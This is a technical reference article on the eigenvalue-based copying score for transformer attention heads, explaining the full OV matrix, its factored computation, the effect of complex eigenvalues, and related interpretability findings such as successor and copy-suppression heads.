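# Eigenvalue-based copying scores for attention heads

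## Attention heads, the output-value circuit and what copying means

The eigenvalue copying score is a number between −1 and 1 that describes an attention head, one of the building blocks of a transformer language model. A score close to 1 suggests that the head copies, meaning that when it picks out a word earlier in the text, it makes the model more likely to produce that word next. Researchers calculate the score from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the model's weights, without running the model on any text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a tool for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network has learned. They considered a high score strong evidence of copying but not proof.

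### Tokens, the residual stream and logits

A language model predicts the next token of a text. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 50,000 entries in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied. Each token is represented by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's position and a 0 for every other vocabulary item. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector gives a single column of the matrix, a fact the derivation below uses twice.

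The embedding matrix W_E has one column of d_model numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying it by a token's one-hot vector gives that token's column. This column is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position. Every layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it. Some layers are MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately. The others consist of attention heads, and only these move information between positions. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector into logits, one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

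Every component adds its output to the residual stream, and W_U is linear, so the logits are a sum with one term per component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this decomposition in full. We can therefore meaningfully ask what one head alone adds to the logits.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

A head's computation has two parts. The first determines where the head attends. At position i, the head uses its matrix W_Q to form a query vector and compares it with key vectors, formed with W_K, at position i and all earlier positions. A softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights A_is, one for each source position s, that sum to 1. These weights are the attention pattern, and W_Q and W_K form the query-key (QK) circuit.

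The second part, the output-value (OV) circuit, determines what the head writes. The value matrix W_V compresses the residual stream at each source position to a vector of d_head numbers, often 64 or 128. The head averages these vectors using the attention weights, and the output matrix W_O expands the average back to d_model numbers and adds it to the stream at position i. The product W_OV = W_O W_V maps the residual stream to itself and has rank at most d_head.

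The attention weights depend on the text, so the head as a whole is nonlinear. To get around this, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with the patterns frozen at the recorded values. If the model has no MLPs and we ignore layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

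Now take a head in the first layer and let t_s be the one-hot vector of the token at position s. The stream there holds W_E t_s. (The models in the 2021 paper add position information only to queries and keys, so it does not enter here.) Passing this vector through the OV circuit and then through W_U gives

logits added at position i = Σ_s A_is W_U W_O W_V W_E t_s = Σ_s A_is M t_s

where M = W_U W_O W_V W_E is the full OV matrix. Suppose the head puts all its attention on one position, and that position holds token j. The sum then has a single term, M times the one-hot vector of j, which is column j of M. If the head spreads its attention, it adds a weighted average of columns.

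So M has one row and one column per vocabulary token. The column is the token the head attends to, and the row is the token whose logit changes. The diagonal entries are the self-logits: how much attending to a token changes that same token's logit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, use the same orientation to study a head in GPT-2 Small that does the reverse of copying. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column, so attending to a token pushes that token's logit down. (They start from each token's vector after the first MLP rather than from the raw embedding.)

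The matrix's orientation is easy to get wrong. Ferrando and colleagues treat vectors as rows and write the matrix as W_E W_OV W_U, which is the transpose of M and has one row per attended token. Transposing changes neither the eigenvalues nor the diagonal, so the score is the same. But a column of the transpose shows which attended tokens raise a given logit, rather than which logits a given attended token raises.

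M also describes only one route through the model. In later layers, the residual stream contains the outputs of earlier layers as well as the embedding, and the layers after a head may transform its output before it reaches W_U. Layer normalisation multiplies the head's contribution by a positive factor that varies by position, and its fixed parts can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices.

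Because of the split, the column for a source token doesn't depend on the current token. Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because attending to "keep" promotes both "mind" and "bay".

An OV circuit that copies does not determine when the head copies or which token it copies, because that depends on the QK circuit. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small transformers, with a vocabulary of six names and two special tokens, on sequences in which one name appears twice and another once. The model had to output the name that appeared once. In a model with a single head, M is an 8 by 8 matrix, small enough to inspect directly, in which each name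 strongly raises its own logit and slightly lowers those of the other names. But the head attends about equally to the two candidates, so it copies both, and the model gives each a probability of about one half.

### Why a single number

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has about 2.5 billion entries, and a one-layer model with twelve heads has twelve such matrices. Elhage and colleagues first looked for the largest entries. Many of these represented copying, which seemed to take up much of the capacity of most heads in their one-layer models. But the largest entries are a tiny part of each matrix, and there are too many others to read. They wanted to detect copying automatically, and it looked like a good candidate for a summary statistic because it amounts to mapping a vector to itself.

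They also needed such a statistic for induction heads, a more elaborate mechanism in two-layer models. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the logit of the token it attends to. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared in a text, an induction head that reaches "Harry" again will promote "Potter". This only works if the head's OV circuit copies, which an eigenvalue test can check from the weights. For large models with MLPs, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) instead defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences, because analysing weights and eigenvalues is much more complicated in those models.

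### Eigenvalues, eigenvectors and the trace

An eigenvector of a square matrix M is a nonzero vector v that M only rescales, so Mv = λv for some number λ, called the eigenvalue. The trace of M is the sum of its diagonal entries.

If a vocabulary has only two tokens, "he" and "she", M might have the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Attending to "he" then adds the first column of M to the logits, which raises the logit for "he" by 2 and lowers the logit for "she" by 1. Multiplying M by the vector (1, −1) gives (3, −3), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. Multiplying M by (1, 1) gives (1, 1), so the other eigenvalue is 1. The eigenvalues sum to 4, and so do the diagonal entries. The two sums are equal for every square matrix, provided one counts repeated and complex eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of M therefore sum to the total of the self-logits, which is the most direct link between eigenvalues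 and copying.

For an attention head, the input and output of M are both lists with one number per vocabulary token, so the same eigenvector can represent both a weighted set of tokens and a pattern of changes to their logits. If the eigenvalue is positive, the weighted set raises its own logits in proportion to their weights. When all the weights are positive, the eigenvector represents a group of tokens that raise one another's logits, such as the different spellings of one word.

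Most eigenvectors have entries of both signs, though, and attention weights cannot be negative, so it helps to think of the eigenvector as a shift in attention. In the example, moving all the attention from "she" to "he" changes the input by (1, −1) and the logits by (3, −3). The positive and negative entries mark two groups of tokens. If the eigenvalue is positive, shifting attention along the eigenvector towards one group raises that group's logits and lowers the other's. Elhage and colleagues suggest male and female words, or singular and plural ones, as examples of such groups. If the eigenvalue is negative, the same shift lowers the logits of the group that gains attention and raises the other's.

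The score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it equals 1 when every nonzero eigenvalue is positive.

### What counts as copying

Elhage and colleagues wrote that they found it hard to settle on the right definition of a copying matrix, and they left several possibilities open.

The narrowest sense of copying is copying the same token, where attending to "cat" raises the logit of "cat". One can check for this by looking at the diagonal of M, or by counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. No real head can do it perfectly, because if each column were zero except on the diagonal, M would have rank 50,000, and its actual rank is at most d_head. Attending to a token must therefore affect the logits of other tokens too, and in the one-layer models similar tokens did get a smaller boost.

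A looser definition of copying includes near-variants. The same word with a capital letter or a leading space is usually a different token, but a reader would still consider it copying if a head attended to one and promoted the other. A test can allow for this by checking whether a token is among the few whose logits rise most when the head attends to it. The copied word may also be split into different tokens. For example, "Ralph" may be a single token when a space precedes it, but two tokens, "R" and "alph", when none does. Elhage and colleagues saw heads that, at "R", attend back to the whole name and promote "alph", which copies the word even though the promoted token differs from the attended one.

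Heads can also copy a property of a word instead of the word itself. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the model should predict "are", so promoting "keys" would not help. In models somewhat larger than those in the 2021 paper, the same researchers often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found a head in Google's Gemma 2B that writes the grammatical number of a sentence's subject along a single direction of the residual stream. Adding the direction they had found in English sentences to the head's output switched the model's Spanish verbs from singular to plural. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found that one head in pythia-1b,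 a model from a different family, carries number from subject to verb through a one-dimensional channel.

To see what eigenvalues such a head would have, we can use a vocabulary of four tokens, "key", "keys", "is" and "are", and compare three possible versions of M. The first is the identity matrix, which copies each token exactly. The second takes any token and promotes every token with the same grammatical number, both nouns and verbs. The third takes only nouns and promotes only verbs with the same number.

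| Version of M | Attending to "keys" adds to "key", "keys", "is", "are" | Eigenvalues | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same token | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Number, any word to any word | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Number, noun to verb | 0, 0, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The first two matrices both score 1, so the score does not distinguish copying tokens from copying a property they share. The third is arguably the most useful for grammar, but its score is undefined because the formula gives zero divided by zero. A matrix with a single channel has at most one nonzero eigenvalue, which equals the dot product of the pattern it reads and the pattern it writes. Here the two patterns have no tokens in common, so the dot product is zero. Copying a property produces a positive eigenvalue only to the extent that the tokens from which the head reads the property are also the tokens it promotes.

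Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that, in the case of the Gemma head, most of the direct contribution towards predicting the right verb comes from later MLPs that use the head's output. M does not include the path through those MLPs.

Heads can also copy the meaning of a word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy the next token from heads that copy whole words of several tokens. The researchers found the second kind by looking for heads whose output just before a word begins raises the probability of that word's second token. Few heads ranked highly for both kinds of copying. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the word-copying heads made the model worse at translating and producing synonyms but left its ability to copy nonsense tokens intact. Disabling the token-copying heads ruined that ability, and with the top 32 disabled, the model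 paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated word for word. The word-copying heads tend to attend to the last token of a word, such as the "ane" of "windowpane", and help the model produce the whole word or its translation, which means much of their effect is off the diagonal of M.

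## Computing the score from the weights

The eigenvalue copying score is a ratio of two sums over the eigenvalues λ_i of a head's full OV matrix M = W_U W_O W_V W_E:

score = Σ_i λ_i / Σ_i |λ_i|

Each eigenvalue counts as many times as it occurs. Positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the numerator but not in the denominator, so the score is −1 when every nonzero eigenvalue is negative and 0 when the two kinds balance. (For a complex eigenvalue, |λ| is its distance from zero in the complex plane.)

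In their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues used the term "eigenvalue-based summary statistic", and "eigenvalue positivity" when comparing the heads of a two-layer model. In their 2022 paper, Olsson and colleagues described the ratio in words, as a measure of what fraction of the eigenvalues are positive. The formula also appears in the demonstration notebook of TransformerLens, a Python library for interpretability research, with the comment that it is "a bit of a hack" but seems to work well in practice.

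The word "fraction" is misleading because the score can be negative and weights eigenvalues by size instead of counting them. Adhikari uses the word for the same formula and reports a positive fraction of −0.65 for one head's query-key matrix. A head with one eigenvalue of 100 and 63 eigenvalues of −1 scores 37/163, or about 0.23, although nearly all its eigenvalues are negative. If all the eigenvalues are real, (1 + score)/2 is the positive eigenvalues' share of the total absolute value, which is 61% in this example.

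Negative scores can also identify negative copying heads, which subtract the vectors they attend to. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) examines models that continue a sequence of vectors, where each vector is a fixed linear function of the one before plus a constant. The OV matrix of a second-layer head resembled the negative identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all negative. The researchers used the score to confirm that the second-layer heads are negative copying heads.

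### The procedure

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, nobody would want to compute the eigenvalues of M directly. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping such a product in factored form, split at its narrowest point. In M, this point lies between W_O and W_V, where the head has only d_head numbers to work with. So we write M = AB, where

A = W_U W_O has one row per vocabulary token and d_head columns, and

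B = W_V W_E has d_head rows and one column per vocabulary token.

Column j of B is the value vector the head computes for token j. A turns a value vector into changes in the logits. Multiplying the two in the opposite order gives BA, a matrix with only d_head rows and columns. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as M, so we can compute the score from it:

```
# W_E: d_model x n_vocab     W_U: n_vocab x d_model
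# W_V: d_head x d_model      W_O: d_model x d_head

A = W_U @ W_O                # n_vocab x d_head
B = W_V @ W_E                # d_head x n_vocab
S = B @ A                    # d_head x d_head
eig = eigenvalues(S)         # routine for general matrices
score = real(sum(eig)) / sum(abs(eig))

# check: both sides are the trace of M
self_logits[j] = dot(A[j, :], B[:, j])     # for every token j
assert sum(self_logits) is close to real(sum(eig))
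```

The code needs an eigenvalue routine for general matrices because BA is rarely symmetric. Linear algebra libraries also offer faster routines for symmetric matrices, but these may read only half of BA and return wrong values without warning. General routines return the eigenvalues as complex numbers. Their sum is real except for rounding error, so the code keeps only the real part of the sum.

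The calculation leaves out the value and output biases. Attention weights sum to 1, so these biases add the same amount to the logits whichever token the head attends to.

### An example with three tokens

Take a head of width 2 in a model with a vocabulary of three tokens:

```
A = [ 2   0 ]        B = [ 1    0    1 ]
    [ 0   2 ]            [ 0  -1/2   0 ]
    [ 1   0 ]
```

The top-left entry of BA is 1·2 + 0·0 + 1·1 = 3. The bottom-right entry is −1/2·2 = −1, and the other two entries are 0. BA is diagonal, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, 3 and −1. The score is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

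With only three tokens, we can also write out M and see what the head does:

```
M = AB = [ 2   0   2 ]
         [ 0  -1   0 ]
         [ 1   0   1 ]
```

Attending to the first token adds the first column to the logits, which raises that token's own logit by 2 and the third token's by 1. The third column is identical, so attending to the third token also raises the first token's logit by 2 and its own by only 1. These two tokens could be a common and a rare spelling of one word, where the head mostly copies the common spelling whichever one it attends to. Attending to the second token lowers that token's logit by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so the head suppresses this token instead of copying it.

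The eigenvector (2, 0, 1) of M has eigenvalue 3 and represents the two spellings, which raise each other's logits. The eigenvector (0, 1, 0) has eigenvalue −1 and represents the suppressed token. The third eigenvector, (1, 0, −1), has eigenvalue 0, so moving attention from the third token to the first does not change the logits. BA lacks this zero eigenvalue, but the score is the same because a zero adds nothing to either sum.

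The self-logits on the diagonal are 2, −1 and 1, which add up to 2, as do the eigenvalues. Two of the three tokens raise their own logit, but only the first raises its own logit more than any other logit. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the tokens copy, or that every token copies at half strength.

### Why the small matrix is enough

Suppose v is an eigenvector of BA with a nonzero eigenvalue k, so that BAv = kv. Multiplying both sides by A gives

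AB(Av) = A(BAv) = k(Av)

so Av is an eigenvector of AB with the same eigenvalue. (Av cannot be the zero vector, because then BAv would be zero too, and kv is not.) The same argument with A and B swapped shows that every nonzero eigenvalue of AB is also an eigenvalue of BA.

This shows that the two matrices have the same set of nonzero eigenvalues. But the score also depends on how often each one occurs, and the argument so far would allow an eigenvalue to occur twice in one matrix and once in the other. To rule this out, let n be the vocabulary size and d the head width, and consider three square matrices of size n + d, written in blocks:

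```
X = [ AB  0 ]     Y = [ 0   0  ]     T = [ I  A ]
    [ B   0 ]         [ B   BA ]         [ 0  I ]
```

Multiplying out the blocks shows that XT and TY both equal the matrix with block rows (AB, ABA) and (B, BA). T is invertible, so X = TYT⁻¹, and X and Y have the same eigenvalues with the same multiplicities. The eigenvalues of a block-triangular matrix are those of its diagonal blocks, so X has the eigenvalues of AB plus d zeros, and Y has those of BA plus n zeros. Therefore AB has the eigenvalues of BA plus n − d more zeros.

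In *The Jordan forms of AB and BA*, Lippert and Strang (2009) trace the full relationship between the two products to a 1951 result by Harley Flanders. The Jordan form of a matrix records its eigenvalues and whether each one has a full set of independent eigenvectors. The Jordan forms of AB and BA can differ only in the part for the eigenvalue zero, which does not affect the score.

The saving is enormous. In GPT-2 Small, which has 50,257 tokens and heads of width 64, M would take up about 10 gigabytes per head in single precision, while BA has 4,096 entries. Standard eigenvalue algorithms take time proportional to the cube of the matrix's side, so going from 50,000 to 64 reduces the work for this step by a factor of almost half a billion. Most of the remaining cost is in forming A and B. To score many heads, one can save on this as well by grouping the factors differently:

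BA = W_V (W_E W_U) W_O

The matrix in brackets has d_model rows and columns and is the same for every head, so we only need to compute it once. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, this cuts the number of multiplications about twentyfold.

If the vocabulary is smaller than the head width, M is the smaller of the two matrices, so there is no reason to avoid it. This can happen in toy models such as Adhikari's, which has a vocabulary of eight tokens.

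### What the numerator and denominator measure

The numerator is the trace of M, and thus the total of the self-logits. BA has the same trace, because tr(AB) and tr(BA) both add up the products A_jk B_kj over all tokens j and all head dimensions k:

Σ_i λ_i = tr(BA) = tr(M) = Σ_j M_jj

The score is therefore positive exactly when the average self-logit is positive. This average weights every vocabulary entry equally, so a fragment that rarely occurs in text counts as much as "the".

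The denominator makes the score independent of the scale of M, because multiplying M by a positive number c multiplies every eigenvalue, and therefore both sums, by c. A head that changes logits by 0.01 can have the same score as one that changes them by 10. The score describes the kind of effect a head has when it attends to a token, and another measurement is needed to find out whether the head matters to the model's output. Ignoring scale has an advantage, because the scale of an individual weight matrix means little. Doubling W_V and halving W_O changes neither the head's behaviour nor the score.

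Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but changes the self-logits, so a head can score well without affecting any prediction. For example, if a head raises every logit by 1 whatever token it attends to, its matrix M consists entirely of ones. The only nonzero eigenvalue of M is then the vocabulary size, and the head gets a perfect score of 1. Subtracting the average row of W_U from every row before computing M avoids this problem. Each column of M then averages zero, and each diagonal entry measures how far a token's own logit rises relative to the average logit.

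In the three-token example, this correction changes the eigenvalues from 3 and −1 to 1/3 and 0, and the score from 0.5 to 1. A vocabulary of three exaggerates the effect. In a real model, the size of the effect depends on how much of the head's output shifts all the logits together. Anyone comparing two published scores should still check that the researchers treated W_U the same way.

The trace alone is a poor substitute for the eigenvalues. *ReDeEP* (2024), a paper on detecting hallucinations in systems that retrieve documents before answering, uses it this way, arguing that eigenvalues take too much computation for models with large hidden sizes. It treats a positive trace as a sign that more eigenvalues are positive than negative. But the computation is only a problem when working with M itself. The size of BA depends on the width of the head, which is often 64 or 128 even in large models.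 A positive trace also doesn't show that most eigenvalues are positive. For example, a head with one eigenvalue of 100 and 63 of −1 has a trace of 37. And without the denominator, the trace grows with the strength of the head, so a strong head that copies a little can score higher than a weak head that only copies.

*ReDeEP* calibrates the trace with Gershgorin's circle theorem. For each row of a matrix, the theorem defines a disc in the complex plane, centred on the diagonal entry, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the row's other entries. Every eigenvalue lies in at least one disc, so if all the discs lay to the right of the imaginary axis, all the eigenvalues would have positive real parts.

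For a matrix like M, however, almost every disc contains zero. M has rank at most d_head, so the smaller matrix formed from the rows and columns of any d_head + 1 tokens is singular. Zero is therefore an eigenvalue of this smaller matrix, and at least one of its discs contains zero. The corresponding disc of M has the same centre and at least the same radius, so it contains zero too. At most d_head discs of M can therefore exclude zero. In GPT-2 Small, at least 50,193 of the 50,257 discs contain zero, and a disc that contains zero cannot guarantee a positive eigenvalue.

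### Software for factored matrices

TransformerLens's FactoredMatrix class stores A and B without forming their product. When a factored matrix is multiplied by another matrix, the class combines the new matrix with one of the factors, so the inner dimension stays small. The demonstration notebook multiplies the OV matrices of all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other to obtain each head's full circuit. It then computes 64 complex eigenvalues per head and takes the ratio. The calculation runs in a few seconds.

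The library treats vectors as rows, so its full circuit is W_E W_V W_O W_U. Its A is W_E W_V and its B is W_O W_U. Both of its products are the transposes of the ones above, so they have the same eigenvalues. Copying formulas from the 2021 paper into this library, or the other way round, usually causes a shape mismatch error. A mistake involving a square matrix may not raise an error, so the trace check is worth running.

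Working with the factors also avoids a small numerical problem. The notebook multiplies a random 5 by 2 matrix by a random 2 by 5 matrix and computes the eigenvalues of the product both ways. The factored class returns −6.29 and 2.31. The ordinary routine returns these two plus three values of less than a millionth, which would be exactly zero without rounding error. Three such values are harmless, but a matrix with 50,000 rows would produce almost 50,000 of them, and they would accumulate in the denominator because it sums absolute values.

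Anyone who starts from the full matrix can sort the eigenvalues by size and keep only the largest r, where r is the matrix's rank. The LessWrong post *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character* does this for a model that reads text character by character. One of the model's 24 heads scored 0.615 and the next highest scored 0.35, so the first was the only candidate for a copying head.

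The TransformerLens notebook also calculates a second score from W_OV, without the embedding and unembedding, so A is W_O and B is W_V. Across the heads of GPT-2 Small, the two scores are highly but not perfectly correlated, and the notebook doesn't explain the outliers. The regrouped formula for BA shows that the scores differ because the first one includes the vocabulary, which enters only through W_E W_U. If that product were a positive multiple of the identity matrix, the two scores would be equal. Papers use the phrase "eigenvalues of the OV circuit" for both versions, so a reader has to check which matrix a reported score refers to.

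### A shortcut that fails for norms

Swapping A and B preserves eigenvalues and traces but can change other properties of a matrix. After publishing the 2021 paper, Anthropic's researchers discovered that their library for low-rank products had wrongly applied the same shortcut to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

The three-token example shows the error. The squared entries of AB add up to 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 11, while those of BA add up to 9 + 1 = 10. The norms can differ much more than this. If A is the column (1, 0) and B is the row (0, 1), then AB has a 1 in its top-right corner and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is 1, but BA is the single number 0.

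To see why the shortcut fails, we can write the squared norm as a trace. For any matrix M, it equals tr(MᵀM), where Mᵀ is the transpose. A trace stays the same when the last factor of a product moves to the front, so

‖AB‖² = tr(BᵀAᵀAB) = tr(AᵀA BBᵀ)

‖BA‖² = tr(AᵀBᵀBA) = tr(AAᵀ BᵀB)

The first line contains AᵀA and BBᵀ, and the second contains AAᵀ and BᵀB. Moving factors from back to front cannot turn one into the other. The first line gives a correct shortcut, since AᵀA and BBᵀ are both only d_head × d_head. In the example, AᵀA is diagonal with entries 5 and 4, and BBᵀ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1/4, so the trace of their product is 5·2 + 4·1/4 = 11.

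The Frobenius norm also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix* defines its norm function this way. Elhage and colleagues suspect that whoever wrote the faulty code applied the rule for eigenvalues to singular values.

The bug affected a diagram meant to show how much each second-layer head in a two-layer model uses what each first-layer head has written to the residual stream. For the later head's keys, the researchers intended to compute the norm of W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V, with the first two matrices from the later head and the last two from the earlier one, and divide it by the norms of the two heads' matrices. The library moved factors from one end of the product to the other and computed the norm of W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ or of W_V W_Qᵀ W_K W_O instead.

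The resulting numbers looked plausible. The faulty measure happened to be very sensitive to the link the researchers were studying, between induction heads and the head that attends to the previous token, and it filtered out other kinds of link. The original diagram therefore showed the second-layer heads drawing on only one first-layer head. In the corrected diagram, that link is just as important, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

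No other diagram in the paper changed, and the copying scores are unaffected because the shortcut is valid for eigenvalues. Comparing each factored operation with the ordinary one on small random matrices would have exposed the bug.

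## What complex eigenvalues do to the score

The three-token head had two real eigenvalues, 3 and −1. Trained heads usually also have complex eigenvalues, which can lower the score well below 1 even when no eigenvalue is negative.

A complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, is the point (a, b) in a plane. Its absolute value is r = √(a² + b²), and its angle θ is the angle between the positive horizontal axis and the line from the origin to the point. The angle is 0° for positive real numbers and 180° for negative ones.

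### Conjugate pairs

The entries of M are real, so its complex eigenvalues come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi. To see why, take an eigenvector v with Mv = λv and change the sign of i throughout the equation. M contains no i and stays the same, so we get

M v̄ = λ̄ v̄

where the bar marks the complex conjugate, the same number or vector with the sign of i changed. So λ̄ is an eigenvalue too. It occurs as often as λ does, because the eigenvalues are the roots of a polynomial with real coefficients, and the non-real roots of such a polynomial pair up. The two members of a pair add up to 2a, which is why the score is a real number for every head.

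The eigenvector of a complex eigenvalue is itself complex, so we can't read it directly as a shift in attention. But we can split it into two real vectors, v = x + iy. Multiplying out Mv = (a + bi)(x + iy) and matching the terms with and without i gives

Mx = ax − by

My = bx + ay

M therefore maps the plane spanned by x and y to itself, scaling every vector in it by the factor r and rotating it by the angle θ. This is an ordinary rotation if x and y are perpendicular and equally long. Otherwise, the rotation follows an ellipse instead of a circle. With a positive real eigenvalue, shifting attention towards a group of tokens raises the logits of the same group, whereas with a complex pair it raises the logits of the group that this rotation leads to.

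Informal accounts of complex eigenvalues often contain small errors. An eigenvector keeps its direction by definition, and the vectors that rotate are x and y. The TransformerLens notebook instead attributes complex eigenvalues largely to operations, such as rotations, that map eigenvectors to different directions. The real and imaginary parts of an eigenvalue each affect both scaling and rotation. The eigenvalue 3 + 4i stretches by 5, not 3, and rotates by 53°, while −1 has no imaginary part but corresponds to a half turn. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, a post about heads that map "hot" to "cold", incorrectly equates the real part with scaling and the imaginary part with rotation.

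### What a pair contributes

A pair on its own adds 2a to the numerator of the score and 2r to the denominator, and a = r cos θ, so

score of a pair = 2r cos θ / 2r = cos θ

A pair at 30° scores 0.87, a pair at 60° scores 0.5, a pair at 90° scores 0 and a pair at 120° scores −0.5. For a whole head, the same substitution gives

score = Σ_i r_i cos θ_i / Σ_i r_i

The score is thus an average of the cosine of each eigenvalue's angle, weighted by the eigenvalue's absolute value. This fits well with the TransformerLens notebook's description of the score as "how positive real" the eigenvalues are.

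Imaginary parts push the score toward 0 because they enlarge the denominator and leave the numerator unchanged, so a negative score rises. *An induction head in disguise*, the post about the character-level model, says they drive the score to 0, but small imaginary parts change it very little. A conjugate pair with a positive real part scores 0.89 if the imaginary part is half the real part, 0.71 if the two are equal, and 0.32 if the imaginary part is three times as large.

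Because the score is an average, heads that behave differently can get the same score. The copying head in that post scored 0.615. A head would get this score if all its eigenvalues were complex and lay about 52° from the positive real axis. A head would also get it if all its eigenvalues were real and the positive ones made up 81% of the total absolute value. The first head would rotate everything it reads, while the second would copy most of it and invert the rest.

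### A head that promotes the next item

Some trained heads do something close to a pure rotation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes successor heads, which respond to an item in an ordered list by promoting the next item, such as "Thursday" after "Wednesday". The researchers tested heads in an 18-layer model on a set of numbers, letters, weekdays and months. They passed each token's vector after the first MLP through a head's OV circuit and the unembedding, and kept only the logits of the other tokens in the set. In the best head, the successor got the highest logit for about 80% of the tokens. Replacing this head's output with its average also reduced the correct successor's logit more than doing the same to any other head.

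The researchers gave no eigenvalues, but we can work them out for an idealised version. Suppose a head deals only with the seven days of the week, and attending to a day adds 1 to the logit of the next day, with Sunday leading back to Monday. Applying M seven times brings every day back to itself, so every eigenvalue satisfies λ⁷ = 1. The seven solutions, called the seventh roots of unity, are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Each solution λ is an eigenvalue, because if we give the days the weights 1, λ⁻¹, λ⁻², …, λ⁻⁶, moving each weight to the next day is the same as multiplying all of them by λ.

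One pair of complex eigenvalues corresponds to a plane of weights that rise and fall once over the week. If the weights peak on Monday, M moves the peak to Tuesday, which is a rotation of a seventh of a full turn, or 51.4°. The other pairs correspond to weights that rise and fall two or three times a week, and M rotates these by 102.9° and 154.3° respectively.

No day raises its own logit, so the diagonal of M is zero and the eigenvalues add up to 0. Their absolute values add up to 7, so the score is 0/7 = 0. For the same reason, the score is 0 for any cycle of length greater than one.

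Besides the successor, Anthropic's best head promoted other members of the same list and the equivalent items in other lists, so "1" also promoted "second" and "February". Suppose our weekday head also adds c to the logit of every weekday, whichever weekday it attends to. This changes only the eigenvalue whose eigenvector gives all the days equal weight, raising it from 1 to 1 + 7c. The eigenvalues now add up to 7c and their absolute values to 7 + 7c, so the score is c/(1 + c). With c = 0.5, the head scores 0.33, even though it still promotes the next day three times as strongly as the day it attends to.

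### Copying mixed with succession

A single head can also combine succession with copying. Anthropic's researchers broke the matrices of all the heads down into shared components, with each head a weighted sum of them. One component promoted successors, and another promoted the attended item and its variants, such as "Monday" and "Mon" when the head attended to "Monday".

Suppose a head adds 1 to the logits of both the attended token and its successor. Its matrix is the identity plus the shift, so its eigenvalues are 1 + ω, where ω runs through the roots of unity. They lie on a circle of radius 1 centred on 1, which touches the imaginary axis at 0 but doesn't cross it, so no eigenvalue has a negative real part.

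If ω has the angle φ, between −180° and 180°, then 1 + ω has the angle φ/2 and the absolute value 2 cos(φ/2). Over a long cycle, the average of 2 cos(φ/2) approaches 4/π. The average eigenvalue is 1, because every self-logit is 1. The score therefore approaches

1 / (4/π) = π/4 ≈ 0.785

Short cycles already come close to this value, with scores of 0.779 for the seven weekdays and 0.790 for the twelve months. This requires the list to close into a circle. If the last item has no successor, M is triangular with ones on the diagonal, so every eigenvalue is 1 and the score is a perfect 1. That score is an effect of eigenvectors that are far from orthogonal.

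So a head can score almost 0.8 without preferring the attended token to its successor. If we raise the successor's share slightly, the head promotes every token's successor more than the token itself, and the score barely changes. The character model's copying head scores lower than this, at 0.615, so a score of that size doesn't by itself rule out a head that always promotes some other token most.

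### Other ways to summarise the eigenvalues

Two simpler statistics are the share of nonzero eigenvalues with a positive real part and the share that are real and positive. The table compares both with the ratio, using heads that add 1 to the attended token's logit and a varying amount to its successor's, in the limit of a long cycle. Each head's eigenvalues lie on a circle centred on 1, with a radius equal to the amount it adds to the successor's logit.

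| Added to the successor's logit | Ratio | Share with positive real part | Share real and positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 100% | near 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.940 | 100% | near 0% |
| 1 | 0.785 | 100% | near 0% |
| 2 | 0.470 | 67% | near 0% |
| 1, with no copying | 0 | 50% | near 0% |

The share of eigenvalues that are real and positive is useless for this purpose. It falls to nearly zero when the head does anything besides copying, because even a tiny amount of succession moves almost every eigenvalue off the real axis. One could count eigenvalues that are nearly real, but the result would then depend on the tolerance chosen.

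The share of eigenvalues with a positive real part is too loose a measure of copying, because it can't distinguish a head that only copies a token from one that promotes the token's successor as much as the token itself. It also counts every eigenvalue equally, so in a head of width 64, sixty negligible eigenvalues affect the score more than four large ones.

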